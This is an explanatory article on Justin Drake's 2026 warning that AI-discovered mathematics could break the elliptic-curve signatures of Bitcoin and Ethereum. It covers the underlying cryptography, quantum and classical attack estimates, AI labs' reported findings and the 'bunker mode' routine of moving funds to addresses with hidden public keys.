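# Justin Drake's warning that AI could break cryptocurrency signatures, and the dispute over "bunker mode"

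## How cryptocurrency signatures work and what it would mean to break them

Bitcoin and Ethereum are the two largest cryptocurrencies. Each is a public ledger, maintained by many computers rather than a bank, that records who may spend which coins. The networks accept a payment only if it carries a valid digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a particular secret should be able to produce. Both networks use the same elliptic curve for these signatures. On 7 October 2026, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports Ethereum's development, warned that mathematics done by AI might break the signatures before quantum computers do, "in the worst case in months not years", as Stone reported in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (2026). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, agreed that the risk was real but advised against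 rushing to move funds. Several well-known cryptographers replied that they saw no evidence for the alarm.

### Keys and ownership

A user of either network begins with a private key, a whole number picked at random from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities (a 78-digit figure). Software computes a matching public key from it in a fraction of a second. The user authorises payments with the private key, and anyone can check that authorisation with the public key without learning the private one. The system's security depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public key.

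Ethereum and most Bitcoin users sign transactions with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, or ECDSA. Bitcoin has also accepted Schnorr signatures since 2021, but they depend on the same mathematical problem, so solving it would break both. *ECDSA*, a primer from the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a signature scheme as three procedures: one generates the keys, one takes a message and the private key and produces a signature, and one takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns true or false. Cryptographers consider a scheme secure if it is unforgeable, which roughly means that nobody can produce a new valid signature without the private key.

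A valid signature shows that the signer knew the private key and that nobody has since altered the amount or the recipient, but not that the signer obtained the key honestly. The ledger has no other test of ownership. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google's quantum computing group that Drake co-authored, defines owning bitcoin as knowing the private key. Banks have other safeguards and can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but blockchains generally offer no recourse, so a single forged signature can mean a permanent loss.

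### The elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points whose coordinates x and y satisfy an equation y² = x³ + ax + b. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number p, so results wrap around when they reach p, as hours do on a clock. One extra point, written O, acts as zero. A fixed rule takes any two points and gives a third, called their sum. Adding a starting point G to itself repeatedly gives 2G, 3G, 4G, and so on.

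A textbook chapter, *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2005), offers an example small enough to hold in the head. Take y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 7. Only five points satisfy it: O, (2, 2), (0, 1), (0, 6) and (2, 5). To check one of them, put x = 2 into the right-hand side. That gives 11, which leaves 4 on division by 7, and 4 is indeed the square of 2. Now start from G = (2, 2) and keep adding:

| Multiple | 1G | 2G | 3G | 4G | 5G |
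|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 6) | (2, 5) | O |

After 5G the sequence repeats. Suppose someone's public key is the point (0, 6). Their private key must be 3, because 3G = (0, 6), and anyone can find this by checking each point in the row.

The general task is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem: given the points G and Q = kG, find k. The private key is k, the public key is Q, and G is a public constant shared by all users. The curve used in practice, secp256k1, has the equation y² = x³ + 7 modulo a prime p just below 2²⁵⁶. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) presents a series of smaller versions of this curve for measuring progress in code-breaking. The smallest works modulo 43 and has 31 points, few enough to solve by hand. The full curve has about 10⁷⁷ points, far too many to find k by trying each multiple of G in turn.

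The forward calculation is easy even at that size because there is a shortcut. For example, computing 1,000G takes 14 operations instead of 999 additions. Doubling G nine times gives 2G, 4G, 8G and so on up to 512G, and since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, five additions then produce 1,000G. For a private key of 256 binary digits, the same method takes a few hundred operations. No comparable shortcut is known for working backwards from the result to the private key.

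ECDSA relies on this asymmetry. To sign, the owner's software condenses the transaction into a number h, picks a fresh random number u, computes the point uG and keeps its x-coordinate, r. It then computes s = (h + kr)/u, with the arithmetic wrapping around at n, the number of points on the curve. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone can check it by computing (h/s)G + (r/s)Q, which uses only public values. If the signer used k, this sum equals uG, so its x-coordinate matches r. The private key k goes into s, but the random u masks it, and recovering it from the public values would require solving a discrete logarithm.

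### An assumption, not a theorem

Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Cryptographers believe that no one can solve it with a feasible amount of computation, and they build on that belief, which they call a hardness assumption.

There are reasonable grounds for it. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in the mid-1980s. According to Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, engineering effort in the decades since has brought faster hardware and constant-factor savings but hasn't changed how the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the curve. Victor Shoup also gave a partial proof in 1997, showing that any method that only adds and compares points, without using their coordinates, needs a number of steps of about the square root of the number of points (when that number is prime, as it is for secp256k1). The theorem doesn't cover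 methods that use the coordinates, so a mathematical break would have to come from one of those.

Such methods exist for the older, closely related discrete logarithm problem, which uses multiplication of whole numbers modulo a prime instead of addition of points. There, a family of techniques called index calculus beats every general-purpose method. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* notes that no analogue is known for most elliptic curves. This is one reason designers adopted them, because without index calculus to guard against, much smaller keys seemed to give the same protection. Some curves are weak, for instance those whose number of points equals p or is a product of fairly small primes. The curve secp256k1 has neither weakness, because its number of points is a very large prime different from p.

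The evidence for the assumption is mostly that capable people have tried to break it and failed. This is real evidence, and most of modern cryptography has nothing better, but it covers only the methods people have tried.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers compare systems by their bits of security. A system has n bits if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each bit lost halves the number of steps.

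For secp256k1, the best general attack on ordinary computers is Pollard's rho method. It steps through the curve's points in a random-looking sequence, recording how each point was computed from G and Q. When it reaches the same point in two different ways, comparing them yields k. The expected number of steps is about the square root of the number of possible points, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday. With about 2²⁵⁶ points, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps. A 256-bit key on this curve therefore provides about 128 bits of security, and "bits" in a news report may refer to either the key length or the security level.

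One of the largest general computations that Dallaire-Demers and colleagues list for curves of this broad type solved a 112-bit problem on thousands of PlayStation 3 consoles. That corresponds to about 2⁵⁶ steps, or 7 × 10¹⁶. The full curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, times as many.

EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that Drake puts current curves at roughly 128 bits of security. He thinks 100 bits would still be beyond any state, but 80 bits could be within a state's reach. He expects a large cluster of graphics processors to manage about 60. The table below converts these figures into time, assuming purely for the arithmetic that a cluster completes 2⁶⁰ steps in a week.

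| Bits of security | Steps needed | Cheaper than today by a factor of | Time on the supposed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (today) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 118 (10 bits lost) | 3.3 × 10³⁵ | 1,024 | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ years |
| 108 (20 bits lost) | 3.2 × 10³² | about 1 million | 5.4 × 10¹² years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 270 million | 21 billion years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 280 trillion | 20,000 years |
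| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3 × 10²⁰ | 1 week |

A discovery that cut the computation needed to break a key by a factor of a million would be a major mathematical result, but every wallet would remain as safe in practice as before. If security fell to 80 bits, however, a government with ten thousand such clusters would need about two years to break each key.

The bottom of Drake's scale looks sound, and perhaps a little cautious. Puzzle-setters have published secp256k1 public keys whose private keys lie in a deliberately narrow range, and by 2025 solvers with graphics processors had cracked one with a range of 129 bits. The method for narrow ranges costs about the square root of the range, which makes roughly 2⁶⁵ steps. (This takes nothing away from ordinary keys, which come from the full range.)

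Better programming or a neat trick typically divides the computation an attack needs by a fixed number, which removes a few bits of security. A method whose computation grows more slowly with the size of the curve, like index calculus for ordinary numbers, could remove dozens of bits at once.

### Hash functions and addresses

A second, quite different barrier, a hash function, usually hides a public key until it is used. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a feasible way to get from the fingerprint back to the data.

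An Ethereum account's address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of its public key, computed with a function named Keccak-256 and written as 40 characters after "0x". Most Bitcoin addresses also contain a hash of the key, though some types publish the key itself. The private key is used to compute the public key, which is used to compute the address, and each step is easy only in that direction. Someone who has seen only the address doesn't have the public key, the point Q, so solving the discrete logarithm problem wouldn't help them. This protection lasts only until the owner spends, because letting the network check the payment's signature reveals the public key to everyone.

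Drake's warning concerns signatures, but Bitcoin's miners, who add new blocks of transactions to the ledger, also rely on a hash function, SHA-256. Popular accounts often conflate the two, while Stone distinguishes them. Breaking SHA-256 would not by itself let anyone take another person's coins, but recovering private keys from public ones would.

### Stolen keys, quantum attacks and classical attacks

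Headlines about "broken" cryptocurrency security cover three quite different events.

The most mundane threat is theft of the private key. A thief might trick the owner into revealing it, plant malicious software or find a backup. Faulty signing software can also expose a key. If it uses the same random number u for two signatures, anyone who notices can compute the private key with school algebra. Trail of Bits describes how even a slight bias in the random numbers can reveal the key, and considers ECDSA fragile but not broken. Key theft and faulty software affect particular people or products, but neither makes the discrete logarithm problem easier to solve.

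A quantum attack would solve the problem itself, but no existing quantum computer is large enough to carry it out. Peter Shor published the method in 1994. In outline, a quantum computer evaluates xG + yQ for an enormous number of pairs x and y in a single combined state. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then reveals a pattern in the results, from which k can be calculated with one division. Longer keys are not a lasting defense because they slow this attack relatively little. Babbush and colleagues estimate that going from a 256-bit curve to a 1,024-bit one would multiply the running time of Shor's algorithm by about 64. The same change would take Pollard's method from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁵¹². The planned remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses schemes based on other problems, mainly involving lattices and hash functions.

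Q-day is the usual name for the day a quantum computer can break today's public-key cryptography. In March 2026 the Google group estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could recover a secp256k1 key in about 18 to 23 minutes. The largest public demonstration that Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, has reported recovered only a 15-bit key, which an ordinary laptop could find at once by trying every possibility. But small demonstrations may be a poor measure of progress. Babbush and colleagues argue that a design that overcomes its scaling problems could quickly go from breaking 32-bit keys to breaking 256-bit keys. Drake puts the chance of Q-day by 2032 at 50%, according to Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032*. Hash functions would be much less vulnerable. Shor's algorithm does not apply to them. Grover's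 algorithm does, but it offers a far smaller speed-up, and the overheads of error correction would cancel most of that gain.

Drake fears that AI could produce a classical attack, meaning one that runs on ordinary computers. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security as Early*, dated 1 December 2026, reports that he expects the danger to begin in 2027 or 2028 and such attacks to need no quantum hardware. He defines a "break" as recovering a private key in about a week on equipment that already exists, such as a large cluster of graphics processors. On his scale, that means security falling from 128 bits to about 60, so a result that left 110 bits would not qualify. When Stone surveyed the dispute on 24 October, nobody had shown a working attack on Bitcoin's signatures, classical or quantum.

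The main difference between the two routes is that a quantum attack requires a computer that is a large engineering project to build, while a classical method could run on rented machines the day somebody found it. Better mathematics also helps the quantum route by bringing Q-day closer. Google's March estimate called for at most 70 million Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time, on at most 1,450 error-corrected qubits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites a newer estimate of 25 to 28 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 such qubits. The reduction in gates came entirely from redesigning the calculation.

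## Drake's case that AI may break elliptic curves before quantum computers do

Drake reached the AI question by way of the quantum one. In a podcast interview of 23 March 2026, Bankless' *Ethereum's Quantum Strategy with Justin Drake* (2026), he said he had stopped thinking of post-quantum cryptography as a hurdle. He had come to see it as a chance for Ethereum to become the first global financial system secure against quantum computers, ahead of Bitcoin and conventional finance. (He therefore has a professional interest in the subject, which is worth knowing but has no bearing on whether the mathematics is right.)

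The Google paper he co-authored appeared the same month. Besides the 70-million-gate design described earlier, Babbush and colleagues gave one that needs fewer than 1,200 error-corrected qubits but up to 90 million gates. Bankless reported that the paper cut the number of physical qubits needed by a factor of about 20 and the attack time to nine minutes. That is about half the time of a full run, because an attacker can finish the part of the calculation that depends only on public constants before choosing a key to attack.

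When the paper came out, Drake raised his estimate of the chance that a quantum computer would crack private keys by 2032 to 10%, according to Decrypt's *Bitcoin's quantum deadline*. He later raised it to 50%, and put the chance by 2030 at 10%. Between the two revisions, a start-up called Oratomic claimed that 10,000 physical qubits made from neutral atoms would be enough to crack a key. Bankless reports that Drake called the figure "mind-bogglingly low", spent a couple of hundred hours studying the technology and decided it was real.

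### The post of 7 October

In an October post that drew millions of views, Drake turned to the threat from ordinary computers. He wrote that it was reasonable to "brace for the possibility" of AI breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, "in the worst case in months not years". He asked the industry to "calmly begin planning for bunker mode", an orderly move of funds to addresses whose public keys nobody has seen. He wanted the largest holders to go first and named four custodians (companies that hold cryptocurrency for others), including Binance and Robinhood. He acknowledged that leaving bunker mode safely would require "post-AI cryptography", which Bitcoin's rules do not yet provide.

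Those words do not amount to a forecast that a break will happen, but the coverage soon reported one. Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, reported on the news site Protos on 8 October that Drake had predicted that AI will "break" elliptic-curve cryptography within "months". Wise quoted only single words and left out the qualifications around them. Wise also wrote that Drake had asked the industry to commence a mass migration, when he had asked it to begin planning one. By 2 December the headline at EconoTimes was that AI "could" weaken cryptography within months, which restores the doubt but still leaves out the worst case.

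The difference matters because a worst case is the earliest date someone considers possible. Anyone who mistakes it for the expected date will think Drake was far more confident than he was, and will think he was wrong if nothing happens in the first months of 2027. But Drake's wording invited the mistake. "Months not years" is easier to remember than the clause before it, and calling on some of the industry's biggest companies by name does not sound like contingency planning.

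### The argument, premise by premise

Drake's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. AI has recently overturned beliefs that mathematicians had held for decades.
2. Elliptic curves have a rich mathematical structure, whereas designers give hash functions as little structure as they can.
3. An undiscovered classical shortcut is therefore plausible for elliptic curves, and much less so for hashes.
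4. A break would cause enormous losses, and moving to safety takes a long time.
5. So holders and developers should start planning now.

The claim about AI and mathematics is true. On 6 October, the day before Drake's post, OpenAI released 372 results by an internal model, which the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed on his blog (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). One is a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing whose standard method dates from 1965 and which many researchers believed to be the best possible. By Aaronson's formula, ignoring overheads, the new method would save less than one part in a trillion of the work on an input of a trillion numbers. On 9 October he wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.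 A result can therefore overturn a long-held belief without making any computation noticeably faster. An attack on secp256k1 would have to become about 3 × 10²⁰ times more efficient to meet Drake's definition of a break.

Before Drake's warning in October, Pimpale (2026) had argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, published on 9 September, that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported in October that the OpenAI release had worried some of the world's leading cryptographers. Drake added a reason to worry about elliptic curves in particular.

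### Structure in curves and in hashes

Structure here means relations between points that always hold, the simplest of which is addition. On the five-point curve of the previous section, the private keys 1 and 3 have the public keys (2, 2) and (0, 6). Adding those two points gives (2, 5), which is the public key for 4. Anyone can add the points without knowing a private key, and checking an ECDSA signature relies on this. Hash functions have no such property, so the fingerprints of 1 and 3 don't help anyone find the fingerprint of 4.

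Elliptic curves also have deeper relations, and Drake's argument depends on them. The Frobenius map raises both coordinates of a point to the power p. It leaves the curve's ordinary points in place but moves points whose coordinates come from larger number systems, following a rule that depends on a single whole number, t. The curve has p + 1 − t points. For the five-point curve, p is 7, so t is 3.

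In 1985 René Schoof used this to count the points on any such curve quickly. His algorithm finds the remainders when t is divided by small primes, then reconstructs t from them. For a curve the size of secp256k1, the 27 primes up to 103 are enough. The algorithm's running time grows as a power of the number of digits in p, whereas that of earlier general methods grew exponentially. This is probably the best precedent for Drake's view, since finding the right use for these curves' structure turned an infeasible problem about them into a routine one. But the number of points on secp256k1 is already public, and knowing it does not reveal anyone's private key.

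Pairings come closer to an attack. A pairing is a function e that combines two points into a number, so that e(aP, bQ) equals e(P, Q) raised to the power ab. In the early 1990s, Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone used one to turn the discrete logarithm problem on certain curves into the older problem about ordinary multiplication, for which index calculus works. The converted problem uses a number system with pᵐ elements, where m depends on the curve. m is at most 6 for the curves they broke, but about 2 × 10⁷⁶ for secp256k1, which makes the numbers involved too long to write down.

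The curve secp256k1 also has a symmetry that most curves lack, which programmers call the GLV endomorphism. EconoTimes describes it as a computational shortcut that may increase exposure. The miniature version of the curve, y² = x³ + 7 modulo 43, has the same symmetry and contains the point (2, 12). Multiplying the x-coordinate by 6 gives (12, 12), which is also on the curve and is 5 times the first point. Multiplying by 6 again gives (29, 12), which is 25 times the first point. Each multiplication by 6 replaces a series of point additions. Software for signing and checking payments uses the same shortcut on the full-sized curve to save time, and an attacker can use it too. The known speed-up for an attacker is about √3, which reduces security by less than one bit.

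A more worrying precedent involves isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an isogeny-based scheme intended to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers had studied its underlying design for about a decade. The attack recovered a key at the lowest proposed security level in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997 that cryptographers had overlooked. It relied on extra points that SIKE's users had to publish. ECDSA users publish nothing comparable, so the attack does not apply to Bitcoin, but it shows that a structured problem can be broken suddenly, on an ordinary computer, with mathematics that was already published. One would also expect AI to be good at searching old literature for overlooked connections.

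Designers of hash functions, by contrast, try to remove any useful relation between input and output by mixing the data in many rounds. This doesn't guarantee security, and researchers found two inputs with the same fingerprint for the hash function MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017. But even for those two, nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown input from its fingerprint, which an attacker would need to do to uncover a hidden public key. Drake's comparison between curves and hashes looks right to that extent.

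Drake's step from "rich in structure" to "plausibly breakable" is a judgement. The Frobenius map and pairings both use the coordinates of points, as Shoup's theorem requires of any fast method, so the structure indicates where a shortcut would come from if there is one, but not whether there is one. Up to the day of the post, every published success had either broken special curves or answered some other question about curves. Forty years of such results can reasonably be read either as a series of near misses or as evidence that the problem is hard. Drake's view would be easier to examine if he had given a probability, because "plausible" could mean one chance in three or one in three hundred.

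### Losses, delay and the call to plan

Most losses from a break would be permanent, and changing a network's signature scheme takes years of design, testing and agreement. According to EconoTimes, Drake said the Ethereum Foundation was targeting mid-2028 for upgrades that would resist both quantum computers and AI, and might go faster.

The call to plan can be sound even if a break is unlikely, just as people insure houses against fires they do not expect. If planning takes little effort and the possible loss is very large, a chance of a few per cent is reason enough. The argument is weaker for carrying out the plan, because moving very large sums brings risks of its own. A warning that frightens people into hurrying could also do damage even if no attack ever comes.

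### How the forecast changed

Drake has since been more specific about timing, and the table compares his estimates for the two kinds of attack.

| When | Kind of attack | Drake's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On release of the Google paper, March 2026 | Quantum | 10% by 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | Quantum | 50% by 2032, 10% by 2030 |
| 7 October 2026 | Classical, found by AI | "in the worst case in months not years" |
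| 1 December 2026 | Classical, found by AI | Risk begins in 2027 or 2028 |

The December window is compatible with the October post. When that post appeared, the window's near end was less than three months away and its far end more than two years away. Drake still gave no probability for this period of risk, so it is hard to compare with the quantum odds. If he gives a quantum break only a 10% chance by 2030, however, a serious classical risk in 2027 or 2028 would come first. *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-generated news report from Basis Desk dated 3 December, attributed to him the further claim that AI had already found an attack, which nobody had confirmed.

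Drake ranks RSA as the first target, EconoTimes reported on 2 December, followed by discrete logarithms in finite fields (the older problem based on multiplication) and on elliptic curves. RSA is an older system, still common on the internet, that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. The order makes sense because mathematicians already have methods for factoring and for the older logarithm problem whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, and AI might improve them. In October there was no established method of that kind for curves like secp256k1, although EconoTimes has since mentioned a reported one that existing computers could not use against wallets. Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses RSA to sign transactions, so if Drake's order is right, their users might see another system fail first. They could not count on that, because a discovery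 about curves might be unrelated to factoring.

Drake expects that a responsible discoverer could prove that a break is possible while withholding the method. His own work includes a precedent. Babbush and colleagues supported their estimates with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a claim is true without revealing why. It let outsiders verify the claimed size of the attack without seeing its design. Someone able to recover ECDSA private keys could give a simpler demonstration by signing a message for a public key generated from an agreed piece of text, since nobody could have known the matching private key in advance.

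Drake estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about nine months behind the AI companies' unreleased models. By that estimate, if an unreleased model found a method for breaking elliptic curves and its owner kept the method secret, the public would have models capable of finding it again about nine months later. Networks could use that time to migrate.

If a company announced a break on 1 January 2027, at the start of Drake's window, the nine months would end on 1 October 2027, about nine months before Ethereum's target. On the present schedule, only a discovery made from about October 2027 onwards would leave enough time. Nine months may also be an overestimate, because the figure compares models only with other models. Human experts who learned that a shortcut existed would know it was worth searching for, and someone who stole it would not need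 to search. The estimate also assumes that the first discoverer is a company that wants to behave well.

### What the laboratories' silence is worth

Another argument is based on what AI companies have not published. In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) remarked on 22 October that cryptography was "conspicuous by its absence" from OpenAI's list of results. He also passed on a report that large AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols. Their silence raises suspicion because the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem is among the most valuable unsolved problems in mathematics, so the companies have surely tried to solve it. If they had failed, they could have reassured everybody by saying so.

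Silence is evidence of a hidden break only to the extent that a laboratory with a break would be more likely to keep quiet than a laboratory without one. To use invented numbers, suppose someone initially sees a 1% chance that a laboratory can break ECDSA, and thinks a laboratory with a break would stay silent 95% of the time. If a laboratory without a break would also stay silent 90% of the time, silence raises the 1% to just under 1.1%. If a laboratory without a break would stay silent only 10% of the time, silence raises it to almost 9%.

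The first case is closer to reality, because laboratories have many innocent reasons to say nothing. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, and a company may have decided not to look for an attack. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Laboratories have not been completely silent, however. In July, as Birch recounts, Anthropic published a weakness its model had found in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme still under evaluation. A company can announce a flaw in such a scheme without endangering anybody's money. With ECDSA, it would have strong reasons to keep quiet about a success and little to publish after a failure, so outsiders would see much the same thing either way.

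The suspicion was nevertheless partly right. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were withholding cryptographic "bombshells", according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a joint statement with Anthropic on 5 December, OpenAI confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

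The weaknesses may not affect Bitcoin's signatures, because "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" could mean RSA, elliptic curves or something else. Mowshowitz records that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, which hints at elliptic curves. P-256 is a different curve from Bitcoin's secp256k1 but the same size. He also thinks that many of the rumours were unfounded, that much of the early talk misread Aaronson, and that "cracked" is the wrong word for what the companies found. The two companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. That is compatible with Drake's forecast, since the risk he describes begins in 2027 at the earliest.

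## What bunker mode asks holders to do and how hiding a public key protects funds

Bunker mode is a routine for holding cryptocurrency so that no address keeps money once outsiders can read its public key. A holder first moves funds to fresh addresses, which have never signed a transaction and whose public keys are hidden behind a hash. After every payment, the holder moves whatever is left to another fresh address, so each address pays out only once. The routine works with existing software and needs no change to either network's rules.

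### Why the attacker has nothing to start from

The attack Drake fears starts from a public key, but a fresh address typically reveals only a 20-byte fingerprint of one. An attacker could still guess private keys, compute the address for each and compare it with the target. A 20-byte fingerprint has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so this would take about 2¹⁶⁰ guesses, some 4 billion times the 2¹²⁸ steps that Pollard's method needs today against an exposed key. A breakthrough on elliptic curves would not reduce the number of guesses.

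Wise describes the hash as an extra step that might protect savers from the first wave of attacks, which makes it sound like a delay. In fact the funds stay out of reach for as long as the hash function holds and the key stays hidden. (A key can also leak in other ways, for instance through an extended public key, a value from which wallet software computes a whole series of public keys.)

The first signature ends this protection. A Bitcoin payment from a hashed address includes the public key, and Ethereum's software computes it from the signature. Thousands of computers then store the key permanently, so the owner cannot hide it again and can only make sure it no longer controls any money.

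### A payment on Bitcoin

Bitcoin's ledger records separate amounts, usually called coins, rather than balances. A payment uses up every coin it draws on, and the payer gets change, as when paying with a banknote. Suppose a holder has a single coin of 100 BTC at a fresh address, A, and owes a supplier 1 BTC.

1. The holder's software generates a new key pair and computes a second fresh address, B.
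2. It prepares one transaction that spends the 100 BTC and creates two new coins: 1 BTC for the supplier and 99 BTC, less a small fee, for B.
3. The holder signs with A's private key and sends the transaction to the network. Anyone can now read A's public key.
4. A miner adds the transaction to a block, usually after about ten minutes. A is now empty, and the ledger shows only a hash for B.

The money is at risk only between steps 3 and 4, when the key is public and the money is still at A. The payment and the sweep are one transaction, so the payment can't go through while the 99 BTC stay behind. If an attack takes about a week, as in Drake's definition of a break, it would last about 1,000 times as long as the wait between those steps, and an attacker who began work on A's key at step 3 would end up with the key to an empty address. Bunker mode would do much less against the nine-minute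 quantum attack in the Google paper, which could finish before step 4.

Most Bitcoin wallets already send change to a new address, but bunker mode also requires the holder to spend all the coins at an address together. If the 100 BTC had arrived at A as coins of 60 and 40 BTC, ordinary software might spend only the larger one, sending 1 BTC to the supplier and 59 BTC to B. The other 40 BTC would stay at A, whose key is now exposed. Spending both coins together moves 99 BTC to B instead. The holder must also stop giving out A as a payment address, since anything that arrives there later has no protection.

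### The same payment on Ethereum

Ethereum keeps one balance for each account, and people tend to use the same account for years, both to pay and to receive. An ordinary transfer has one recipient, and the rest of the balance stays in the sender's account. A holder with 100 ETH who pays a supplier 1 ETH therefore leaves 99 ETH in an account whose public key is exposed, and usually needs a second transaction to move it.

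The holder can send the two transactions in either order. The table gives the balances in ETH, ignoring fees.

| Stage | Old account | Fresh account | Supplier | Amount behind an exposed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either transaction | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first, if it is the payment | 99 | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| After the first, if it is the sweep | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| After both | 0 | 99 | 1 | 0 |

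Sweeping first is the safer order, because only 1 ETH is at risk if something delays the second transaction. Wise says the sweep should ideally go into the same block as the payment. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a holder can sign both transactions in advance and submit them together. Some newer wallets can combine them into one. A gap of an hour would do no harm if an attack takes a week, so using the same block is a margin of safety in case an attack is faster.

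The fees are trivial. A plain transfer cost about eight cents at the rate and ether price that Basis Desk displayed on 3 December. Moving everything else that belongs to the account takes more work. Tokens, such as the stablecoins that track the dollar, are separate entries under the same address, and each kind needs its own transfer, so a holder with five kinds has five more transactions to sign. The holder may also have to close loans and deposits in financial applications and reopen them from the new account, and everyone who pays into the old account needs the new address. The holder has to repeat all of this after making the next payment.

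Bunker mode is a much bigger change for Ethereum users than for Bitcoin users, because an Ethereum address serves as both a lasting account and a public identity, while Bitcoin users routinely replace their addresses.

### Which addresses hide the key

A new address does not always hide the public key, because some Bitcoin formats put the key on the ledger as soon as money arrives, before the owner has signed anything.

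| Type | Recorded when money arrives | When outsiders can read the key | Suitable for bunker mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, early pay-to-public-key | The public key | Immediately | No |
| Bitcoin, pay-to-public-key-hash (begins with 1) | A hash of the key | After the first payment out | Yes, until then |
| Bitcoin, pay-to-script-hash (begins with 3) | A hash of the spending conditions, which normally include one or more keys | After the first payment out | Yes, until then |
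| Bitcoin, SegWit (begins with bc1q) | A hash of the key or of the spending conditions | After the first payment out | Yes, until then |
| Bitcoin, Taproot (begins with bc1p) | A public key | Immediately | No |
| Ethereum, ordinary account that has never sent a transaction | Part of a hash of the key | Not yet | Yes |
| Ethereum, ordinary account after its first transaction | Part of a hash of the key | Already, from the signature | No |

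Pay-to-public-key dates from Bitcoin's launch in 2009. Taproot, which brought in Schnorr signatures in 2021, is the newest Bitcoin type in the table, but it exposes the key just as early. Drake's definition of a fresh address, which Torpey quoted in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (2026), excludes Taproot because it requires that the key "remain hidden behind a hash". A holder who remembers only "use a new address" could miss that condition, move everything to Taproot, and end up worse off than before.

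An Ethereum account that has never sent a transaction may also have exposed its public key. Some websites ask users to log in by signing a message, and whoever receives that signature can compute the public key from it, even though nothing appears on the ledger.

### Who should move first, and how fast

Torpey reported that Drake's October post put the largest holders first but warned that a hurried migration would do more harm than good. That order makes sense because, if each key takes a week to break on a large computing cluster, a thief will start with the keys that control the most money. Unlike most individuals, big custodians also have staff who can rehearse and check a transfer.

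On 3 December he said that individuals with less than $10 million need not act, according to Basis Desk, which took its account from the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained. He said custodians should change addresses every time they spend and take eight to twelve weeks over the migration, which would end between 28 January and 25 February 2027 if it began that day. He treated Binance as a more urgent case and said it should empty two exposed Bitcoin addresses "ASAP".

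At that day's price, $10 million was about 178 BTC. By the close on 6 December, a fall in the price had raised that to about 215 BTC, so a dollar threshold is only a rough guide. The reasoning behind an exemption for small holders is easier to defend than any exact figure. Drake speculated in December that the security of secp256k1 might drop to about 85 bits. At that level, the cluster imagined earlier, which completes 2⁶⁰ steps in a week, would need more than 600,000 years to break one key. Only a state or a similarly rich attacker could consider it, and such an attacker would be unlikely to target a wallet holding a few thousand dollars. If security fell to 60 bits, each key would take a week, and the exemption would look much too generous.

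Customers who keep coins on an exchange have no key to hide because the exchange holds it, so the safety of those coins depends on what the exchange does.

### What Binance did

Binance has since carried out the first half of the routine on a very large scale. It announced on 5 December that it would move its cold-wallet holdings (coins whose private keys it keeps offline) to addresses whose public keys had never appeared on the ledger. It described the move as a precaution against quantum computers and said it had seen no public evidence that they could break the major networks' signatures, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Moves Cold-Wallet Holdings in Post-Quantum Security Upgrade* (2026). The company told customers to do nothing and to ignore messages offering a "wallet-migration upgrade", which could be scams.

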